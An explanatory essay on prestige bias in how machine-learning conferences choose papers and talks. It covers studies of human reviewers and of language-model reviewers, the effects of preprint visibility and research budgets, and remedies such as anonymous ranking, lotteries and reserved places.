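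Bias may come from area chairs as well as reviewers. Tran and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between a university's rank and its papers' scores at ICLR from 2017 to 2020. But when papers had the same average score, area chairs were more likely to accept those from the top ten universities, an advantage equivalent to 0.15 extra points. Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Cornell accounted for most of this advantage. Papers from Google and DeepMind had no detectable advantage, and Microsoft's did worse than their scores predicted.

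Reviewers' scores are an imperfect control for quality. An area chair also reads the reviews and the authors' replies, and authors at the top universities may have answered criticism better. The scores could also contain reviewers' biases. After accounting for the senior author's citation record, Tran and colleagues estimated that a paper with a 50% chance of acceptance would have had about a 57% chance if it came from a top-ten university. They called this effect significant, but its *p*-value of 0.072 is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

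Evidence from other fields is mixed. Tomkins and colleagues describe an experiment at the *American Economic Review* that randomly hid or showed authors' names on 1,498 papers. Showing names helped authors from middle-ranking institutions but made no significant difference to those at the top or bottom. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* bases the conclusion in its title on a study of how researchers judge abstracts. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* notes that controlled studies are few, often cover a single journal or conference, and can reach incompatible conclusions.

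The machine-learning studies are dated. ICLR now receives many times more papers than it did then, and many reviewers use language models. The evidence still supports hiding authors' names where possible, since the clearest experiments found that reviewers score papers differently when they see the names.

### Do AI reviewers favour famous universities?

A conference could ask language models to rank thousands of published papers, but the models might have the same bias. *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025. Each model rated the same paper several times, with only the invented author's details changed. The study compared ratings when that author was placed at one of eight highly ranked universities with ratings when the author was placed at one of eight lower-ranked ones.

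A language model gives each possible rating a probability. Its final rating is normally the most likely one, but researchers can also average all the ratings, weighted by their probabilities. The table shows results for papers that ICLR accepted.

| Model and type of rating | Better with the highly ranked university | Better with the lower-ranked one | Same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, final | 25.2% | 7.4% | 67.4% |
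| GPT-4o Mini, final | 15.3% | 6.2% | 78.5% |
| Ministral 8B, final | 4.3% | 1.5% | 94.2% |
| Ministral 8B, weighted average | 68.6% | 26.6% | 4.8% |

Ministral looks almost neutral in its final ratings, but the weighted averages usually favour the highly ranked university. These percentages count every gap, even one of 0.01 points, so they don't measure how large the gaps were. Such small gaps wouldn't matter for accepting papers, but they could matter a great deal if a conference used the averages to rank papers for talks.

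The models sometimes gave the affiliation as a reason. One review included the line "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign." Another mentioned a University of Lagos affiliation as a possible concern about resources. All nine models also gave higher ratings more often to an author with 100 publications at top venues than to one with none.

*Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller effect when GPT-4o-mini acted as editor and reviewer. The study attributed ten published papers to invented authors at Harvard, Stanford or two less prestigious public universities in the same states. The model rated papers attributed to the less prestigious universities about 1% lower in quality as editor and 0.6% lower as reviewer. As reviewer, it recommended rejecting them 7.2% of the time, compared with 6.7% for papers attributed to Harvard or Stanford. All ten papers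 had passed review at a leading journal, so a small penalty would change the recommendation for few of them.

A more recent test, Alharbi's *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), found no effect from affiliation. It gave two open-weight models 165 submissions to ICLR 2026. One model's scores averaged 7.44 out of 10 with prestigious affiliations, 7.38 with obscure ones and 7.43 with no names. The obscure institutions were fictitious, so the models could not have learned a bad reputation for them.

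These models were also poor judges. Their average scores were between 7.0 and 8.1 for every group of papers, including clear rejections that human reviewers had scored at 3.4 on average. With ordinary reviewing instructions, they found only 12.1% of the errors that Alharbi had planted. A reviewer that gives nearly every paper a similar score has little room to favour anyone, so the result is weak evidence about how a model that can tell papers apart would behave.

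None of the three studies tested the much stronger models that reviewers could use by late 2026. Their results are a reason to test each new model for bias before using it to select papers, but they don't show how large the bias would be now.

Howell and colleagues suggest that names are easier to hide from AI reviewers than from people, because a model is given only the text. But GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten papers, even though the published versions appeared after its training data ended. That data presumably included earlier versions and news coverage. The researchers had to alter the titles and abstracts until the model no longer recognised the papers. A conference would have to do the same, which would be hardest for widely discussed preprints from famous labs.

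### Being seen more often

People can also favour famous labs without judging their papers differently, because they can recommend only what they have seen. In the experiment with the Nobel laureate's name, fame affected whether people agreed to review the paper. Huber, Inoua and colleagues report in *Association Between Author Prominence and Peer Reviewers' Willingness to Review* that 38.5% of the people who answered an invitation naming Smith agreed to review the paper, compared with 28.5% when the invitation named Inoua.

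WSDM's reviewers also chose what to read partly by affiliation. Those who could see authors' names had 13% higher odds of bidding for a paper from a top university than those who couldn't, and 17% higher odds for one from a top company. They also bid for fewer papers, averaging about 20 each compared with 25 for the others. They may have used the names to narrow the list quickly.

Preprints have a similar effect in machine learning. In 2021, Rastogi and colleagues asked ICML reviewers whether they had already seen papers in their own area outside the review process. The reviewers had seen 10.9% of the preprints from the ten top-ranked institutions and 7.2% of those from other institutions. Authors at better-ranked institutions were also more likely to post preprints. Fame may not explain the whole gap, because these institutions may work on more popular subjects.

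Suppose a conference has 100 equally good papers and 20 of them come from famous labs. If people are equally likely to notice any paper, and the organisers choose ten talks at random from the noticed papers, the famous labs can expect two. If people are *k* times as likely to notice each of their papers, the expected number is

10 × 20*k* / (20*k* + 80) = 10*k* / (*k* + 4).

With *k* = 2, this gives about 3.3 talks, although nobody has judged any paper unfairly.

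| What happens | *k* | Expected talks from famous labs |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's papers are equally visible | 1 | 2.0 |
| Famous labs' papers are as visible as in the ICML survey | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Famous labs' papers are twice as visible | 2 | 3.3 |
| They are twice as visible, and judges are 1.5 times as likely to choose them | 3 | 4.3 |
| They are twice as visible, and two people must notice a paper independently | 4 | 5.0 |

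The last two rows show how modest advantages multiply. Asking for a second nomination makes visibility count twice, even though it sounds like a safeguard against favouritism.

Social media can increase the advantage of well-known labs. They start with more followers, so a conference that counted online attention as interest would partly be measuring how many followers a lab has. Sankaralingam, who cites Weissburg and colleagues' 2024 work on social media, argues that relying on it penalises researchers who stay off platforms such as X for personal or ethical reasons, including concern about misinformation.

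The evidence that preprints have made conference decisions more biased is weaker. Tran and colleagues found that papers from Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Cornell had a large advantage at ICLR 2020, equivalent to 0.67 points on the average score, if they were on arXiv during review. Papers on arXiv from other universities had no significant advantage. But the researchers had singled out these three universities because area chairs seemed to favour them, which makes a chance result more likely. Authors may also have chosen to post their better papers on arXiv.

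At ICML 2021, the gap in acceptance rates between papers posted on arXiv and other papers was about the same whatever the institution's rank. The correlation between rank and acceptance was slightly stronger among papers that were not on arXiv (0.16, compared with 0.11 for those that were). Preprints therefore can't explain most of the famous institutions' success there. They may matter more for selecting talks after publication, when people choose for themselves what to read.

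### What money can buy

Hiding names and making every paper equally visible would not remove the advantage of a large budget. If only three companies can train a model of a certain size, only they can report the results. A committee that wants to hear about the largest experiments would choose those companies' papers even if it had no prejudice in their favour.

Choosing large experiments for talks may be a good choice, because an audience can learn a lot from work it couldn't do itself. The danger is that people start to treat scale as a general sign of quality. Sankaralingam's limits on the experiments reviewers may demand would protect smaller groups when reviewers check soundness, but they wouldn't stop selectors from favouring the groups with the biggest experiments when they choose talks.

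Organisers can reduce this advantage through the criteria they announce. They could reserve one session for results at the largest scale and another for methods that a university group can use on its own equipment. Giving more weight to adoption, as the Impact Market does, could help or hurt small groups. A small group's method may spread quickly if it is cheap to run, but a rich lab can pay engineers to maintain its code and answer users' questions.

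Large experiments are also hard to disguise. Tomkins and colleagues accept that nobody could make a paper about a large, well-known system anonymous. A reviewer who sees how much computing power a paper used may guess the lab, so well-funded labs can still benefit from their names even when the organisers hide them.

### Invitations, workshops, ratings and tokens

Invited talks depend most on being known, because speakers usually submit nothing and organisers think of people whose work they have read or heard about. If famous labs had a fifth of the suitable speakers, but those speakers were twice as likely as others to come to mind, the labs could expect two of six invited talks instead of 1.2.

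Hiemstra nevertheless suggested in October 2026 that conferences might have only invited speakers. He argued that this would give conferences a chance to better represent women and researchers from low-income countries, while submitted papers could go online. He gives no figures on whom conferences invite now.

His suggestion could work if the organisers looked beyond their own contacts. They could invite speakers from underrepresented countries without relying on a review process to select them, but they could also invite their friends. Newcomers can submit papers to today's conferences without knowing anybody, so an invitation-only programme would need open nominations to give them a similar chance.

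Workshop organisers can't be anonymous either, because reviewers judge a proposal partly on who will run the workshop and speak at it. A famous speaker can therefore help a proposal within the rules. Some of this is reasonable, since a good speaker makes a better workshop, but reviewers may find it easier to recognise fame than skill at speaking.

For 2026, NeurIPS asked reviewers to consider diversity too. It limited each workshop to eight organisers and each person to two proposals, which stops a few well-connected people from putting their names on many. These limits don't restrict how many workshops invite the same speaker or how many organisers come from one lab.

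Requiring a minimum number of community ratings can greatly amplify differences in visibility. Suppose volunteers choose papers independently, and papers from famous labs get 12 ratings on average while other papers get six. If organisers consider only papers with at least ten ratings, about 76% of the famous labs' papers would qualify, compared with 8% of the rest. In the example with 100 equally good papers, famous labs would then expect about seven of the ten talks. Assigning ten raters to every paper would bring the expected number back to two, if the raters did not favour famous names.

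In the Impact Market, the tokens that investors must spend on assigned papers would help in the same way, but only partly. Sankaralingam admits that without such rules, investors would read papers from their own social networks and favour established authors. Suppose that a fifth of the 600 papers at his simulated conference, which has 200 investors, come from famous labs, and that each of these attracts twice as many freely spent tokens as an equally good paper from elsewhere. Each paper from a famous lab would then receive about 47 tokens in total, compared with 30 for the other paper. The compulsory tokens would cut the famous labs' advantage from 100% to 56%.

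### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to rank papers before anyone knows who wrote them. A conference could check soundness and have people rank anonymous summaries, as Arbuzov and colleagues propose, then publish the papers with the authors' names. The ranking would take readers about two hours per paper. The organisers would have to choose talks before seeing how other researchers used the papers, whereas Bengio wanted them to pick work that had proved valuable over a year or two.

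Anonymity would be imperfect but still useful. Rastogi and colleagues cite a survey of three double-blind conferences, where reviewers guessed at the authors in 14% to 30% of reviews. Of those guesses, 72% to 85% named at least one author correctly. So reviewers correctly named an author in roughly 10% to 26% of all reviews, though others may have recognised the authors without saying so.

*Nudging science towards fairer evaluations* describes a trial in which IOP Publishing, a physics publisher, strongly encouraged authors to remove their names but did not require it. The policy started at different times in different journals, and the data covered 156,015 submissions to 57 journals. *Association between author metadata and acceptance* (2022) reports that the policy increased positive reviews by 2.4% and acceptances by 5.6% for low-prestige authors, and slightly reduced both for high-prestige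 ones. But prestigious first authors were less likely to remove their names. If this became common knowledge, reviewers might treat anonymity as a sign that an author was unknown, so a compulsory rule would be safer.

Conferences could protect anonymity further by restricting preprints. In 2021 the Association for Computational Linguistics barred authors from posting their papers from a month before the deadline until the end of review. A similar rule at ICML that year would have affected 918 of the 1,934 preprints that Rastogi and colleagues found online, because authors had posted the others earlier. It would also have made readers wait months for the work. Russo (2021), in *Some Ethical Issues in the Review Process of Machine Learning Conferences*, prefers to let authors post anonymously on sites such as arXiv, which would still get work to readers quickly but deny authors immediate credit.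 Rastogi and colleagues suggest the easier step of giving the version under review a different title and abstract.

Organisers could also draw lots among papers that seem about equally good. This takes almost no effort and removes the judges' preferences from the final choice, but it can't help papers that nobody noticed. In the example where famous labs are twice as visible and judges also favour them, a lottery among all papers that were noticed would reduce those labs' expected number of talks from 4.3 to 3.3. Only a lottery among all papers would reduce it to 2. Conferences have used lotteries to allocate registrations and reviewing capacity, but those uses don't show whether audiences would get equally good talks.

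Reserved places work more directly. If the organisers kept four of the ten talks for authors outside famous labs, and the famous labs were twice as visible in the competition for the other six, the famous labs could again expect two talks. The audience loses nothing if the papers are equally good, but otherwise a reserved place may replace a better talk with a weaker one. Some people may also assume that a speaker in a reserved place did not deserve it.

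The organisers would also have to decide who counts as an outsider. Rastogi and colleagues gave each paper the rank of its best-ranked institution, so one co-author from a famous university put it in the top group. A conference that did the same would not count a student at a small university as an outsider if they had a co-author at a famous one. If it looked only at the first author, a famous lab could qualify by listing an outside collaborator first.

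Term limits for selectors would bring in people who know different authors. This would reduce favouritism towards colleagues more than respect for famous institutions, which the new selectors might share. At ICLR 2020, 26 of 115 area chairs worked at Google or DeepMind, yet Tran and colleagues found no significant advantage for those companies' papers. Having many selectors from one company therefore doesn't prove that they favour it. Frequent turnover also leaves fewer experienced selectors, a problem NeurIPS had with its many new area chairs in 2025.

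The rating scale may also affect how much reviewers favour well-known authors. ICLR replaced a ten-point scale with four possible ratings in 2020, and Sun and colleagues found that the link between authors' prestige and acceptance became significantly weaker. With fewer ratings, reviewers may have less room to give a famous author a small bonus. But other things could have changed that year. A coarser scale can also make scores less informative, as seems to have happened at ICLR 2027, so a conference might reduce bias this way but choose worse papers overall. Russo would have reviewers compare or rank papers instead of scoring them, which could avoid the loss of detail.

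Anonymous ranking with assigned readers looks like the best starting point for choosing talks, because it addresses both name recognition and visibility and has the most evidence behind it. Reserved places would be a reasonable addition if the organisers said openly that they wanted to hear from a wider range of people.

### Does openness reduce bias or only reveal it?

If conferences published who was considered for an invitation and who was chosen, outsiders could look for bias. ICLR's public records already made possible the studies by Tran and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues. Publishing such data would take little work beyond recording institutions consistently and protecting people who were considered but not chosen.

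The figures would mean little for a small programme. In the example with ten talks, a fair draw would give famous labs three or more talks about 32% of the time. A conference would need to combine several years of invited talks to tell a persistent pattern from luck.

A large programme would reveal a pattern sooner. The NeurIPS 2025 main track had 77 orals. Suppose famous labs wrote a fifth of the eligible papers at a conference with that many. They could expect about 15 orals if every paper had the same chance of selection, and luck alone would rarely take the number above 23. If their papers were equally good but twice as visible, the expected number would be about 26.

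But a count of 26 wouldn't show whether the labs had benefited from their names, their visibility or better work. Separating these explanations would require further comparisons, such as asking some selectors to judge the same papers without names. The WSDM chairs did this, and their results led them to recommend that the conference strongly consider hiding names from all its reviewers.

Openness reduces bias only if someone acts on what it reveals. It could also make bias worse for a while, because people who can see which papers a famous researcher has backed may look at those papers first. The Impact Market's delays in publishing investments would prevent some of this, but they would also make favouritism slower to detect. An author might miss out on a job because well-connected people backed one another's papers, and leave the field before outsiders learned the investors' names.
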